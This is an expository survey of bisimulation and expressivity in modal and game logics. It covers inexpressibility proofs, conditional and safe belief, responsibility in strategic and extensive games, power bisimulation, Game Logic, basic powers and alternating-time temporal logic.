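In general, the construction from the Hennessy-Milner proof, applied round by round, gives a formula that distinguishes two states. Each round combines formulas from earlier rounds, so if two states are separated in round k, some formula with at most k nested operators is true at one and false at the other.

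The answer to whether two states are bisimilar comes with either a relation showing that they are or a formula showing that they are not. Both are easy to check, so the reader does not have to trust the search that found them.

### Proving that no formula will do

A language can define a notion over a class of models if one of its formulas is true, in every model of the class, at exactly the states where the notion applies. Giving such a formula shows that the notion is definable. To show that no formula defines it, one has to rule out infinitely many formulas at once. It is enough to find two states in models of the class that are bisimilar for the language, where the notion applies to only one of them. A defining formula would be true at one state and false at the other, but by the invariance theorem bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas.

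For example, no formula built from ⟨a⟩ and K_i can define "p is true at every state of the model". Take a model with a single state, where p is true and everyone waits forever. Make a second model by adding an unconnected state where p is false. Relating the two p-states gives a bisimulation, since no arrow or ~ᵢ link leads from the p-state to the extra state. The two p-states therefore satisfy the same formulas, although p is true everywhere only in the first model. *Knowledge on a Budget* (2026) uses bisimulation to show that, in its own models of knowledge, a knowledge operator cannot define the operator "true at every state".

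If bisimilar states always agree on a notion, a single pair of them cannot prove that the notion is inexpressible. For example, bisimulations preserve common knowledge, but no formula built from K_A and K_E expresses "it is common knowledge that p". The proof uses a different pair of models for each candidate formula. For a formula of depth k, the first model is a chain of states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ₊₁ joined by alternating ~_A and ~_E links, with p false only at sₖ₊₁. The second is the same chain with p true throughout. A formula of depth k evaluated at s₀ depends only on the states up to sₖ, so it has the same truth value in both chains, although p is common knowledge at s₀ only in the second.

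### Conditional belief, knowledge and safe belief

Suppose that E, in the game with the hidden first move, finds it more plausible that A played a than b. E then believes that c wins, without knowing it. Demey studies models that represent such attitudes. Besides ~ᵢ, each agent has at each state w an order ≤_w, where x ≤_w y means that at w the agent considers x at least as plausible as y. The order is reflexive and transitive. It may leave two states incomparable, but every non-empty set of states has most plausible members, meaning members to which the agent prefers no other member strictly. For a single agent, two operators use the order:

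- Conditional belief, B^α φ, is true at w if φ is true at all the most plausible states among those where α is true and which the agent cannot tell from w. It describes what the agent believes on the supposition that α.
- Safe belief, B⁺φ, is true at w if φ is true at every state that the agent cannot tell from w and considers at least as plausible as w itself.

In the example, E safely believes at u that c wins. At v, E also believes this, but the belief is false and therefore not safe.

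Demey's theorem is that knowledge (K) and safe belief (B⁺) together cannot define conditional belief. For a language with K and B⁺, Z must match ~ links and also links from a state to the indistinguishable states that are at least as plausible. The following two models prove the theorem.

| | M | M′ |
|---|---|---|
| States | w and v, which the agent cannot tell apart | w′ and v′, which the agent cannot tell apart |
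| p is true at | w and v | w′ and v′ |
| q is true at | w only | w′ only |
| Order at the first state | w strictly more plausible than v | w′ and v′ incomparable |
| Order at the second state | w and v incomparable | w′ and v′ incomparable |

Let Z link w to w′ and v to v′. Linked states satisfy the same atoms. The knowledge clauses hold because each model has a single cell and every state in it has a partner. The safe belief clauses hold because each state is the only one at least as plausible as itself, and Z links it to its partner. So w and w′ satisfy the same formulas built with K and B⁺.

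B^p q is true at w and false at w′. At w the most plausible p-state is w itself, where q is true. At w′ neither state is more plausible than the other, so both count as most plausible, and q is false at one of them, v′. Therefore no formula built with K and B⁺ can define B^p q.

The pair of models printed in Demey's proof is different and does not work. In the first model, q is true at both p-states, but in the second it is true at only one of the two, so K(p → q) distinguishes the models. The theorem is still correct, as the pair above shows.

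The result depends on the class of models. In M, the agent cannot tell w from v but ranks the two states differently depending on which of them is actual. Demey calls a model uniform if this never happens, and shows that in a uniform model an agent always knows its own conditional beliefs. If a model is uniform and also leaves no two indistinguishable states incomparable, then B^α φ is equivalent to

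¬K¬α → ¬K¬(α ∧ B⁺(α → φ)).

In fact uniformity is enough, with a slightly longer formula:

K(α → ¬B⁺¬(α ∧ B⁺(α → φ))).

This means that for every α-state s there is an α-state t, at least as plausible as s, such that φ is true at every α-state at least as plausible as t. If φ is true at all the most plausible α-states, t can be any of them that is at least as plausible as s. Conversely, if the formula is true, φ is true at each most plausible α-state s, because s is as plausible as any t that could be chosen for it. Any two models that prove Demey's theorem must therefore include one that is not uniform.

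Demey also proves the converse, that knowledge and conditional belief cannot define safe belief. Both models again have two indistinguishable states, with p true only at the first, which is w in one model and w′ in the other. The two states are incomparable in plausibility in the first model and equally plausible in the second. Either way, every member of a set of states counts as most plausible in it, so conditional beliefs are the same in both models. But B⁺p is true at w, where safe belief depends only on w, and false at w′, where it also depends on the second state, v′.

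Step 2 of the procedure is circular in this second proof, as Demey points out. The truth condition of B^α φ refers to the states where α is true, so Demey's clause for it has to cover every formula α. Checking the clause requires knowing that linked states agree on all formulas, which the bisimulation was supposed to establish. Baltag and Ciná (2016), in *Bisimulation for conditional modalities*, removed the circularity by using sets of states in place of formulas. Their clause applies to any sets X in the first model and X′ in the second such that Z never links a member of one to a state outside the other. Each most plausible member of X must then be linked to a most plausible member of X′, and vice versa. In the induction for invariance, the sets of states where α is true in the two models automatically qualify as X and X′.

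With the new clause, Demey's second pair takes one line to check. Z is one-to-one, so X′ consists of the partners of X's members, and every member of both sets is most plausible. These bisimulations are closed under unions, so a largest one exists, but the number of sets to check doubles with each additional state.

Andersen, Bolander and colleagues (2015), in *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief*, required plausibility orders without incomparable states and defined a bisimulation that compares only the most plausible member of each class of similar states. If each agent's cells are finite, states are bisimilar exactly when they agree on all formulas about conditional belief, and the same holds for degrees of belief and for a version of safe belief. They also proved that the logic of conditional belief is strictly less expressive than that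 of safe belief, and that the logic of degrees of belief is incomparable in expressivity with both. In an earlier paper they had been confident that the three logics were equally expressive.

The two findings are compatible because a definition has to be a single formula that works in all models, whereas two states agree only if every formula has the same truth value at both. Belief to degree j means that something is true at all states down to the j-th level of plausibility. To show that this cannot define conditional belief, Andersen and colleagues built two models for each number k. Both have k + 1 levels of ordinary states, followed by two less plausible states, x and y. Only x and y satisfy q, and only x satisfies both q and r. In one model x is more plausible than y, and in the other y is more plausible than x. Belief in r conditional on q is therefore true in the first model and false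 in the second, but belief operators of degree up to k never reach x or y. As with common knowledge, each formula fails to distinguish some pair of models, but no pair is indistinguishable by every formula, because belief to degree k + 1 distinguishes the two models for k.

### Two kinds of responsibility

Philosophers distinguish at least two ways of being responsible for an outcome: having been able to prevent it, and having ensured it. In *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2021) study both for games in which all agents act once, simultaneously and perhaps without full information. They evaluate formulas at plays, each consisting of an initial state, the actions taken and the outcome. An agent is blameworthy for φ if φ came true and the agent had an action that it knew beforehand would prevent φ. An agent sees to it that φ if it knew when it acted that its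 action guaranteed φ, and did not know beforehand that φ was unavoidable.

The example is an execution by shooting. A single shooter is blameworthy for the death and sees to it. In a firing squad whose members shoot together, nobody can prevent the death alone, so no member is individually blameworthy. But each knows that firing guarantees the death, so each sees to it. If some of the rifles hold blanks and nobody knows which, no member is blameworthy or sees to it.

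Write ST_a φ for "a sees to it that φ". Naumov and Tao prove that a is blameworthy for φ exactly when

φ ∧ ST_a ¬ST_a ¬φ.

Since φ came true, the action that a chose did not guarantee ¬φ. So a's choice guarantees that a does not see to ¬φ. For a to see to this, it must also have been avoidable as far as a knew, which means that some available action would have guaranteed ¬φ. Agent a is to blame for not taking that action.

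No definition exists in the other direction, even with an operator for what an agent knows before acting. The proof uses two games with one player, Alice, and one initial state.

| Alice's action | Possible outcomes in the first game | Possible outcomes in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| a | p | p |
| b | p | p or not p |
| c | p or not p | p or not p |

Suppose Alice plays b and p comes true. In the first game she saw to it that p, because b guarantees p and c does not. In the second game she did not, because p could have been false even though she played b. Naumov and Tao show by induction that the two plays agree on every formula about knowledge and blameworthiness.

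The paper does not use the word "bisimulation", but its argument fits the procedure. Let Z link a play of the first game to a play of the second if they have the same outcome. The knowledge clauses hold because both outcomes are possible in both games. Blameworthiness depends on the outcome and on what the available actions could have guaranteed, so its clause requires each action in one game to have an action in the other with the same possible outcomes. This holds because each game has an action that guarantees p and one that leaves it open. Only "seeing to it" depends on the action actually taken, and action b has different possible outcomes in the two games.

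The definition of blameworthiness fails when agents move one after another. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, considers game trees in which every agent sees all earlier moves. An agent is counterfactually responsible for φ if φ is true in the outcome and the agent had a strategy to prevent it at some point. To see to it that φ, an agent must have been able to guarantee φ from the start, kept this ability throughout, and made the move that ruled out the last outcome without φ.

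Shi's example is a clemency procedure in Montana, in which a board either denies a prisoner's petition or recommends it to the governor, who then grants or refuses it. If the board denies the petition, the board sees to it that the prisoner stays in prison, but is not counterfactually responsible for this, because it could not have freed him without the governor. If the governor grants clemency, both are counterfactually responsible for the release, since either could have prevented it, but neither sees to it, because neither could have guaranteed it from the start.

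Shi proves that neither notion can define the other, using a technique that *Truth Set Algebra* (Knight, Naumov and colleagues, 2022) introduced as an alternative to bisimulation. The truth set of a formula is the set of points in a fixed model where it is true; in Shi's games the points are the outcomes. The technique is to find a family of sets that contains the truth sets of the atoms and is closed under the operators of the language. If the truth set of the target formula lies outside the family, no formula of the language is equivalent to the target formula.

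To show that seeing to it cannot define counterfactual responsibility, Shi uses one game with four outcomes. An agent first picks who makes the final choice: a, who chooses between w₁ and w₂, or another agent, who chooses between w₃ and w₄. The atom p is true at w₁ and w₃. Consider a family of four sets: {w₁, w₃}, {w₂, w₄}, the empty set and the set of all outcomes. Complements and intersections of these sets are also in the family. Nobody can guarantee p or ¬p from the start, and nobody can see to something that is true in every outcome, so applying "sees to it" to any of the four sets gives the empty set. But a is counterfactually responsible for p only at w₁, where a could have chosen w₂, and {w₁} is not in the family.

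For the other direction, Shi knew of no single game that would work and built one for each candidate formula. If the formula contains N operators for counterfactual responsibility, the game has N + 4 outcomes. Agents a and b take turns either to stop, which ends the game at the next outcome in the list, or to continue, and p is false only at the first and last outcomes. Each operator can change the pattern of truth values at most one place further in from the last outcome, so after N operators the formula still has the same truth value at w₂ and w₃. Yet a sees to it that p at w₃, where a stopped the game, and not at w₂, where b did.

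*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) also uses truth set algebra, to show that none of four permission operators is definable from the other three, and describes the technique as needing one model where bisimulation needs two. On a finite model, though, both techniques look for two points that agree on every formula of the language and differ on the notion. This is because the truth sets of a language with ¬ and ∧ include every union of classes of points that agree on all its formulas, so a set that is not a truth set must separate two such points. In Shi's first game these are w₁ and w₃. The techniques differ in how they prove the agreement. A bisimulation needs a matching clause for each operator, which is hard to find for an operator like Shi's that depends on strategies and on the whole path of play. Truth set algebra needs only a calculation of what each operator does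 to a few sets, but the calculation has to be redone for each new model, while a bisimulation clause, once found, works for any pair of models.

### Formulas about bisimulations themselves

One can also turn the procedure round and ask whether a modal language can express that a relation is a bisimulation. Burrieza, Soler-Toscano and Yuste-Ginel (2025), in *A meta-modal logic for bisimulations*, treat two models and a relation Z between them as one structure and add an operator [b]. At a state of the first model, [b]φ is true if φ is true at all its Z-partners in the second, and ⟨b⟩φ if φ is true at some partner. They write □ and ◇ for the steps inside each model, of which there is only one kind. Three kinds of formula then correspond to the clauses of a bisimulation:

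- atoms: l → [b]l, for every atom or negated atom l;
- zig: (⟨b⟩p ∧ ◇[b]q) → ⟨b⟩(p ∧ ◇q);
- zag: ⟨b⟩◇p → ◇⟨b⟩p.

The first formula must be true at every state of the two given models. The other two must remain true however the atoms are reassigned, so they describe Z itself. For the zig formula, suppose that w has a partner w′ and a step to v. Let p be true only at w′ and q true exactly at the partners of v. The left side is then true at w, so the right side must be too, which means that w′ has a step to some partner of v, as the zig clause demands. For the zag formula, let p be true only at one state that w′ can step to.

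No set of formulas in this language can express that Z is non-empty. Burrieza and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for the structures in which Z is a bisimulation. They also show that deciding whether a formula can be true in such a structure is PSPACE-complete, as it is for basic modal logic without [b]. When they checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, they found gaps in the handwritten versions and had to rethink several points of the completeness proof.

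## Same moves or same powers: when two turn-based games count as equal

Matching moves one by one is a strict test, and some pairs of games fail it even though each player has the same control over the result in both. The answer to van Benthem's question of when two games are the same therefore depends on whether one compares the moves, only the results that players can bring about, or something in between. The games here are finite and turn-based, and both players see every move except in games with hidden moves.

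### The Distribution games

Van Benthem's standard example is a pair of games between A and E with possible outcomes p, q and r:

- In the A-first game, A either ends play at p or passes the choice to E, who picks q or r.
- In the E-first game, E goes left or right. After left, A picks p or q. After right, A picks p or r.

The games come from the distributive law of propositional logic, under which p ∧ (q ∨ r) is equivalent to (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r). Two players can evaluate a formula by playing a game in which A attacks it by choosing a part at every ∧, and E defends it by choosing a part at every ∨. The A-first game evaluates the left side of the law, and the E-first game evaluates the right side.

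No action bisimulation (one whose zigzag clauses match moves) links the two starting states, because A can end the A-first game at p in one move, whereas the E-first game always takes two.

We can also compare games by what the players can force. A power of a player is a set of outcomes that the player can force the game to end in. Each strategy gives the player a power, which is the set of outcomes still possible when the player follows it.

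| Game | Player | Strategy | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-first | A | end at p | {p} |
| A-first | A | pass | {q, r} |
| A-first | E | pick q if A passes | {p, q} |
| A-first | E | pick r if A passes | {p, r} |
| E-first | A | p after left, p after right | {p} |
| E-first | A | q after left, r after right | {q, r} |
| E-first | A | p after left, r after right | {p, r} |
| E-first | A | q after left, p after right | {p, q} |
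| E-first | E | left | {p, q} |
| E-first | E | right | {p, r} |

A player who can keep the result inside a set can also keep it inside any set containing that one. The last two of A's strategies in the E-first game therefore give A no new powers, because A can already force {p}. A different player moves first in each game, but in both games A's powers are {p}, {q, r} and all sets containing either, and E's are {p, q}, {p, r} and all sets containing either.

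### Power bisimulation

To compare powers at every state of two models M and N, van Benthem keeps the atoms clause of an ordinary bisimulation and replaces the clauses for moves. A power bisimulation is a relation Z between their states that satisfies the atoms clause and, whenever s Z t, these two:

- power zig: for each player i, if i can force a set U from s, then i can force some set V from t such that every state in V has a Z-partner in U;
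- power zag: the same with the roles of s and t exchanged.

U and V are sets of final states. In power zig, a state in U may lack a partner in V, since i may be able to force a narrower set of outcomes from t than from s.

For the Distribution games, let Z link the two starting states and any two final states with the same outcome, including both final states where p is true in the E-first game. The only powers that need thought are the two extra ones that A has in the E-first game, {p, q} and {p, r}. For {p, r}, power zag requires a set that A can force in the A-first game, each of whose members has a partner in {p, r}. The set {p} meets this condition, and it also works for {p, q}. The atoms must not include markers for whose turn it is, because the starting states would then satisfy different atoms.

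The matching language has a forcing modality {i}φ, which is true at a state if player i can force the game to end in a state where φ is true. At the start of both Distribution games, {A}(q ∨ r) is true, but {A}q and {A}r are false because E chooses between q and r.

Power bisimulations preserve every formula built from atoms, ¬, ∧ and {i}. The only new case in the induction is {i}φ. If {i}φ is true at s, then i can force some set U from s with φ true throughout U. By power zig, i can force a set V from t such that each v in V has a partner u in U. φ is true at u, so by the induction hypothesis it is true at v. So φ is true throughout V, and {i}φ is true at t.

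The converse also holds on finite models, by the Hennessy-Milner argument with an added layer of disjunctions. Suppose that i can force U from s, but that every set V which i can force from t contains a state v that differs from each member of U on some forcing formula. Then, for each V, every member of U satisfies a forcing formula that is false at v, and the disjunction of these formulas is true throughout U and false at v. The conjunction of these disjunctions over all V is true throughout U but fails somewhere in every V, so i can force it from s but not from t.

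An action bisimulation between two finite game trees is also a power bisimulation, provided that atoms mark whose turn it is and which states are final. Van Benthem states this without a proof, but the argument is short. Let s Z t, and let σ be a strategy by which i forces U from s. Playing from t, i keeps an imaginary play going from s alongside the real one:

1. On i's turns, σ picks a move in the imaginary play, and action zig supplies a matching move for the real one.
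2. On the opponent's turns, the opponent moves in the real play, and action zag supplies a matching move for the imaginary one.

The current states of the two plays stay linked, so both plays end together. The imaginary play has followed σ and ends in U. Every final state that the real play can reach is therefore linked to a state in U, as power zig requires. The Distribution games show that the converse is false.

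### Between moves and powers

Although the Distribution games give the players equal powers, they feel different to play. In the A-first game, A can put E in a position to choose between q and r. In the E-first game, no such position ever arises. Van Benthem describes three relations that register some of these differences without tracking every move. Two simpler pairs of games help to tell them apart:

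- Merged moves. In one game E either ends play at p or moves on and then picks q or r. In the other, E picks p, q or r at once.
- Idle move. In one game E picks p or q. In the other, A first moves left or right, and E then picks p or q whichever way A went.

One of the three relations extends powers to positions in the middle of play. The formula {{E}}φ is true if E can steer the game to some state, final or not, where φ is true, whatever A does. Then

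{{A}}({{E}}q ∧ {{E}}r)

is true at the start of the A-first game and false at the start of the E-first game. The corresponding bisimulation has the same clauses as power bisimulation, except that U and V may contain intermediate states. It ignores idle moves, but not merged ones: in the game with two successive choices, E can reach a position from which p is out of reach while q and r are both still available. Van Benthem left open whether clauses closer to those for single moves could define the same relation.

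In a digression of the same paper, drafted in 2001, van Benthem gives the name "game bisimulation" to a relation far more specific than a bisimulation between game structures in general. It makes use of turns:

- If the same player is to move at both linked states, the usual zigzag clauses apply.
- If E is to move at one state and A at the other, then every state that E can move to must be linked to every state that A can move to.

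The relation matches a fragment of modal logic whose only modalities have the form

(turn_E ∧ ⟨E⟩φ) ∨ (turn_A ∧ [A]φ),

together with the same form for A. Here ⟨E⟩φ means that some move of E leads to φ, and [A]φ that every move of A does. The modality says that φ comes next if E wants it to, whoever is to move.

The clause for different players links a state where E moves to one where A moves only when neither player's choice makes any difference. If every state that E can move to has the same partners, then all these states satisfy the same formulas of the fragment, and so do all the states that A can move to. The clause fails for the idle move, because it would have to link the outcome p to a position where E still has to choose. Van Benthem observes that the relation does not quite match the forcing of intermediate positions, says he is "not totally happy" with it, and leaves improvements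 to the reader.

The last of the three, which van Benthem calls alternating bisimulation, ignores how a player divides up consecutive choices. (Alur and co-authors use the same name for a different relation, between games with simultaneous moves.) A maximal move of a player is a sequence of that player's moves that ends only when the game is over or the other player's turn comes. An alternating bisimulation has zigzag clauses only for maximal moves. It links the two machines that produce ab and ac if E makes both steps, but not if A makes the second, because then A chooses between b and c in one machine and E chooses in the other. Any alternating bisimulation is also a power bisimulation, because one can cut every strategy into maximal moves and match it piece by piece.

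| Relation | Distribution games | Merged moves | Idle move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action bisimulation | different | different | different |
| Van Benthem's "game bisimulation" | different | different | different |
| Forcing of intermediate positions | different | different | same |
| Alternating bisimulation | different | same | different |
| Power bisimulation | same | same | same |

### Building equivalent games from equivalent parts

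Comparing powers directly requires a list of strategies, and their number explodes as games get longer. For games made up of smaller games there is a shortcut. Game Logic, which Rohit Parikh introduced in 1985, has expressions for such composite games. Its two players are Angel and Demon, who move around a board of states. The expressions are built up as follows:

- an atomic game g: Angel moves along a g-arrow, and loses if there is none;
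- a test φ?: nothing happens if φ is true, and Angel loses if it is false;
- a choice α ∪ β: Angel decides which of the two games they play;
- a sequence α ; β: they play α, then β from wherever α ended;
- an iteration α*: before each round Angel decides whether to play α again, and loses by never stopping;
- a role reversal αᵈ: they play α with the players' roles exchanged.

The formula ⟨α⟩φ is true at a state if Angel can play α from that state in a way that guarantees φ at the end. For example, if E is Angel, the game in which A plays a or b and E replies with c or d, with every move visible to both players, is written (a ∪ b)ᵈ ; (c ∪ d). The formula ⟨(a ∪ b)ᵈ ; (c ∪ d)⟩p is true at the game's starting state r.

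Write R_α(X) for the set of states from which Angel can force α to end in X. For a sequence,

R_{α;β}(X) = R_α(R_β(X)),

because Angel must get α to end somewhere from which β can be made to end in X. For role reversal, with S the set of all states,

R_{αᵈ}(X) = S ∖ R_α(S ∖ X).

In αᵈ, Angel plays Demon's role from α, and she can force an outcome in X exactly when Demon, now in Angel's role, cannot force an outcome outside X.

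Pauly (1999), in *Game Constructions that Are Safe for Bisimulation*, proved that an ordinary bisimulation Z between two boards, whose clauses mention only the atomic games, also matches powers in every composite game. Let Z[X] be the set of states in the other model that have a partner in X. A game α is safe if, whenever s Z t and s is in R_α(X), t is in R_α(Z[X]), and likewise from t to s. Atomic games are safe because, if Angel can move from s to a state in X, action zig gives a matching move from t into Z[X]. The proof then shows that each construction preserves safety. It relies throughout on monotonicity, which means that if Angel can force a set, Angel can force any set that contains it.

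For the sequence α ; β, suppose α and β are safe, s Z t, and s is in R_α(R_β(X)). Since α is safe, Angel can play α from t so that it ends in Z[R_β(X)]. Each state in Z[R_β(X)] has a partner in R_β(X), so it is in R_β(Z[X]) because β is safe. By monotonicity, t is in R_α(R_β(Z[X])), as safety of α ; β requires.

For role reversal, suppose that α is safe, s Z t, and s is in R_{αᵈ}(X), which means that Angel cannot play α from s so that it ends outside X. We need to show that Angel cannot play α from t so that it ends outside Z[X]. Suppose Angel could. Since α is safe in the direction from t to s, Angel could then play α from s so that it ends among the partners of states outside Z[X]. These partners all lie outside X, because every partner of a member of X is in Z[X]. So Angel could play α from s to end outside X, which contradicts our assumption. A one-way simulation from s to t would not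 be enough, because the argument uses safety from t back to s.

The case of a choice is immediate, and the case of a test uses the invariance of φ, which the same induction proves. For iteration, let T be the set of states all of whose partners are in R_{α*}(Z[X]). One can check that T contains X and every state from which Angel can force α to end in T. R_{α*}(X) is the smallest set with these two properties, so T contains it.

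Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of Game Logic. We need to check the zigzag clauses only for the atomic games on the board. A game of twenty rounds with two options in each has more than a million possible histories, but a bisimulation between two boards shows that the game gives the players matching powers on both. The same bisimulation covers a game of thirty rounds, or one in which Angel decides when to stop.

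A year later Pauly, in *From Programs to Games*, proved a converse. If a new way of combining games, such as a form of parallel play, yields games that are monotonic, safe for bisimulation and definable in first-order logic on boards of this kind, then those games can already be built from test, choice, sequence and role reversal. Without role reversal, the same constructions give only games in which Angel makes every choice, and such games amount to ordinary programs.

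### What a strategy leaves open

Comparing powers misses a strategy that A has only in the E-first Distribution game. There, A can decide to pick q after left and p after right, and E then chooses between p and q by going left or right. A cannot offer E this choice in the A-first game, because ending at p excludes q and passing excludes p. The usual definition still counts {p, q} among A's powers in both games because {p, q} contains {p}.

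*A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra* (van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist, 2018) therefore studies basic powers. A basic power is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible under some strategy, with no supersets added. A's basic powers are {p} and {q, r} in the A-first game and {p}, {q, r}, {p, q} and {p, r} in the E-first game, so the two games are no longer equivalent. The clauses for powers already require every state in V to have a partner in U, and a basic power bisimulation also requires every state in U to have a partner in V. The matching modality says that a player has a strategy under which φ is true at every possible outcome and each of the formulas ψ₁, …, ψₙ is true at some possible outcome. At the start of the E-first game, A can guarantee p ∨ q while leaving both p and q possible.

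Bisimilar games can give a player different basic powers. Suppose that A has one move, leading to a state m, where E picks p or q. E's basic powers are {p} and {q}. Now give A two moves with the same label, each leading to its own copy of m. The new game is bisimilar to the first, but E can pick p at one copy and q at the other, which adds the basic power {p, q}. The example also shows that the shortcut for composite games fails for basic powers. The opening part, in which A moves to m by one route or by either of two, gives both players the same basic powers in the two versions, and the part that follows is the same game, but the combined games give E different basic powers.

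Van Benthem and his co-authors fix this by allowing relational strategies, which may leave several moves open at a turn instead of prescribing one. E can then leave both p and q open at m, so {p, q} is available in both versions. With relational strategies, action bisimulations again preserve basic powers, and replacing games in a sequence with equivalent ones gives an equivalent sequence. The Distribution games remain different, because A still cannot leave exactly p and q open in the A-first game.

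Another remedy is to hide moves. If E cannot see which copy of m the play has reached, E must pick the same outcome at both. If A cannot see E's opening move in the E-first game, A must choose between "p in either case" and "q after left, r after right". A's basic powers then shrink to {p} and {q, r}, as in the A-first game.

The question of when two games are equal connects logic with older work in game theory, which *On Game Equivalences* (Ghosh, 2021) reviews. In 1952 F. B. Thompson listed four transformations of games with hidden moves, among them merging a player's successive moves and swapping the order of two moves. These transformations can turn any two finite games with the same reduced strategic form into each other. The strategic form is the table that gives the outcome for each pair of strategies, and reducing it removes duplicate rows and columns. Basic powers contain less information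 than this table because they record which outcomes occur in each row and column, but not where.

### Which sets can be powers

If only powers matter, one might drop the moves altogether and describe a game by two families of sets, one for each player. Not every pair of families will do. Powers in a finite game with open moves satisfy three conditions:

- monotonicity: any set containing a power is a power of the same player;
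- consistency: every power of A overlaps every power of E, since otherwise the two could force contradictory results;
- determinacy: if one player cannot force a set, the other can force its complement, by Zermelo's theorem.

Van Benthem proves that these conditions are also sufficient. Given two families that satisfy them, let A choose a set from A's family and let E then choose an outcome in that set. A has the right powers. E can force exactly those sets that overlap every set in A's family. By consistency, these include all the sets in E's family. Conversely, if a set U overlaps every set in A's family, the complement of U is not in that family, so by determinacy U is in E's. Every finite game with open moves therefore has the same powers as some game with two moves. If moves may be hidden, determinacy can fail, as in the game with the hidden first move. Monotonicity and consistency are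 then sufficient.

For basic powers, van Benthem and colleagues replace these conditions with three others: each player has at least one basic power, every basic power of one player overlaps every basic power of the other, and every outcome in a basic power of one player also belongs to some basic power of the other. Any two families with these properties are the players' basic powers in some two-step game with a hidden first move. In that game, A chooses a set X from A's family, an outcome x in X, and a number, 0 or 1. Without seeing this, E chooses a set Y from E's family, a number, 0 or 1, and a rule that names an outcome in both X and Y for every move A might have made. If the numbers match and x is in Y, the outcome is x. Otherwise, it is the outcome E's rule names for A's move.

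The numbers ensure that no outcome drops out. A could have named any outcome in Y with a matching number, and E could have named any outcome in X with a number that does not match. So A's move leaves exactly the outcomes in X possible, and E's move leaves exactly those in Y. For games with open moves, the corresponding question was left as a conjecture, and two steps are not always enough. For example, if A can end the game at p or pass to E, who can end it at q or pass back to A for a choice between r and s, no game with two open moves gives the same basic powers.

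Recent work extends the idea to single rounds in which agents act simultaneously. In *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*, Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) call the exact set of results that a coalition's joint action leaves possible its actual power. In their example, robots a and b control a warehouse gate. Robot a can open it, close it or delegate the decision to b. In one version delegation works, and in the other the gate closes when a delegates. Each coalition can guarantee the same results in both versions, but only the first version gives robot a an action after which the gate may end up either open or closed.

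For two agents, Chen and colleagues prove that a family of sets for each coalition comes from such a round exactly when four conditions hold:

1. The coalition with no members has at most one actual power, which contains every possible result.
2. No actual power is empty.
3. Every actual power of a coalition lies inside some actual power of each smaller coalition within it.
4. Every actual power of a coalition is a union of actual powers of each larger coalition that contains it.

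The theorem holds with or without each of three assumptions: that agents always have an available action, that a joint action has only one result, and that agents can act independently. Independence fails, for example, when two people share a room with one chair, because either can sit down but not both. Each assumption adds one matching condition on the powers, so the theorem covers eight kinds of game.

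With three agents the four conditions still hold but no longer suffice. A joint action of a, b and c determines one for a and b and another for a and c, and these must agree on what a does. The four conditions compare a coalition only with larger or smaller ones, so they cannot enforce agreement between coalitions that only partly overlap. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) solves the problem for any finite number of agents by considering profiles, each consisting of one actual power for every coalition. This gives a characterisation for the four kinds of game that do not assume independence. When agents can act independently, as in the standard models, the natural condition on profiles is still too weak, and the paper's characterisation has to refer to abstract indices that stand in for the joint actions.

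## Simultaneous moves and what a coalition can guarantee

When agents act at the same time, a coalition must commit to its actions in each round before it sees what the others do. Alternating-time temporal logic describes what the coalition can then guarantee over a whole play, which may go on forever. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, developed it for computer systems that run in an environment they do not control. The logic's bisimulation compares, round by round, which outcomes a coalition can rule out. In this section, all agents see the whole history of play, so they can carry out any strategy.

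### ATL and ATL*

ATL* has state formulas, which are true or false at a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of an infinite play. State formulas consist of atoms, combinations with ¬ and ∧, and formulas ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, where A is a coalition and ψ a path formula. Every state formula is also a path formula, and one can combine path formulas with ¬, ∧, X ("next") and U ("until"). Atoms, ¬ and ∧ work as usual. The other truth conditions are:

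- A state formula is true of a play if it is true at the play's first state.
- Xψ is true of a play if ψ is true of what remains after removing the first state.
- ψ U χ is true of a play if, for some n ≥ 0, χ is true of what remains after removing the first n states, and ψ is true of what remains after removing any smaller number.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at s if A has a joint strategy σ, meaning one strategy for each member, such that ψ is true of every play that starts at s and follows σ.

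A strategy here picks an available action for every finite history. The formula Fψ, read "at some point ψ", is short for ⊤ U ψ, and "always ψ" is ¬F¬ψ. ATL is the part of ATL* in which every "next", "until" and "always" comes directly after its own ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

The 2002 paper gives the example of a railway crossing where a train asks to enter a gate and a controller grants, denies or delays the request. While the train is outside and has not been granted entry, ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩¬F(in gate) is true, because the controller can keep it out forever. ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F(in gate) is false, because the train cannot guarantee entry alone, but ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩F(in gate) is true, because the two can guarantee it together. Expressing a goal such as "either the requests stop at some point or there are infinitely many grants" requires ATL*.

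A nested ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ lets the members of A choose new strategies. *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, 2007) gives the example of an agent who can stay put or leave. Leaving makes p true for one step and false forever after. An agent who always stays put remains able to make p true next, but never does so. The formula "the agent can guarantee that it is always able to make p true next" is therefore true in ATL, even though p never becomes true under the strategy that guarantees it.

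Simultaneous moves also allow situations that neither side controls. Suppose two agents each show heads or tails, and p is true in the next state exactly when the coins match. Agent 1 cannot force p, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xp is false. Agent 2 cannot prevent p, so ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X¬p is false too. In a turn-based game where every joint action has exactly one result, one of these formulas would be true.

### Comparing what a coalition can rule out

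Let α be a joint action of A, meaning one available action for each member, and let out(s, α) be the set of states that can come next if A plays α at s. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, introduced alternating bisimulation. For a coalition A, it is a non-empty relation Z between the states of M and N such that, whenever s Z t, the same atoms are true at s and t, and:

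- coalition zig: for every joint action α of A at s there is a joint action β of A at t such that every state in out(t, β) has a Z-partner in out(s, α);
- coalition zag: for every joint action β of A at t there is a joint action α of A at s such that every state in out(s, α) has a Z-partner in out(t, β).

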